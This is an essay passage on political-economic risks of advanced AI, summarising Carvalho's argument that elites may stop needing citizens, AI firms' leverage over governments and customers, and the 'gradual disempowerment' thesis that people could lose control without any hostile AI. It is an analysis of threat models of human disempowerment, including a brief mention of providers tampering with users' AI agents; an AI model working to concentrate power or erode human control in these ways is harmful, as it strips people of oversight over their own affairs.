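
### When governments no longer need their people

Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that governments might lose the will to share. He describes a conflict among humans in which AI changes the balance of power. He presents it as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

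He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power to democratic states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. They also had reason to pay for schools and healthcare, because they needed capable workers. If AIs and robots can do the work, elites no longer have that reason, and if AIs can also monitor and distract the public, unrest becomes less of a threat. Unlike Olson's bandit, a ruling group that lived on the output of machines would not need to keep its subjects productive.

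Carvalho expects public finances to have the same effect. As people lose their jobs, income tax revenue would fall just when more of them need support. The government would have to turn to AI companies for money, which would give those companies a say in how it is spent. Countries without such companies would be worse off, because a foreign firm can move its profits to a tax haven.

The companies could also take income through prices. Suppose a firm replaces staff who cost $1 million a year with an AI service that costs $300,000. Once the firm has reorganised around the service, going back might cost $1.5 million a year. If there is no comparable rival, the provider can then raise its price to almost $1.5 million. It could also punish people by giving them worse service, and a victim might never be able to prove that someone had tampered with his AI agent.

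Carvalho accepts that companies would have much less of this power if good AI were cheap, and he cites the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, as a sign that it might be. But he thinks the threat to democracy would remain however many AI companies there were, because it comes from elites no longer needing workers.

He adds a problem for the theory of comparative advantage, which takes people's skills as given. If people expect AIs to outdo them, they may stop learning difficult skills, leaving fewer skilled people for others to learn from. This loss of skill could lower the value of human work further than improvements in AI would alone.

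Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AIs take over these roles, voting and consumer choice weaken, as does the pressure to keep people content. This can happen without any AI being hostile or planning a takeover, because a company that keeps people in charge of decisions that AIs make better will lose business to one that doesn't. Economic power then shapes politics and culture, which change the economy further, until people can no longer reverse the process.

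If they are right, people could lose control of what happens to them even if Assadi's property system survived. For example, shareholders might keep all their shares while a government that no longer needed shareholders rewrote the tax code.

One reply is that people would have capable AIs working for them, as lawyers and financial advisers do now. These AIs could warn people that they were losing power and help them organise. This might work well if the AIs were trustworthy. But when two advisers disagree about something no human can check, their client has little basis for choosing between them. Honest advice also doesn't remove the competitive pressure. Each company's adviser may correctly tell it that it will fail unless it replaces its staff, even though all the owners would prefer that no company did.

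Another reply is that people still hold the votes and the property, so they can write protections into law while people are still needed. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of how well this might work, since their governments depend less on their people's labour and taxes. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy long before it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. But its government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and army.
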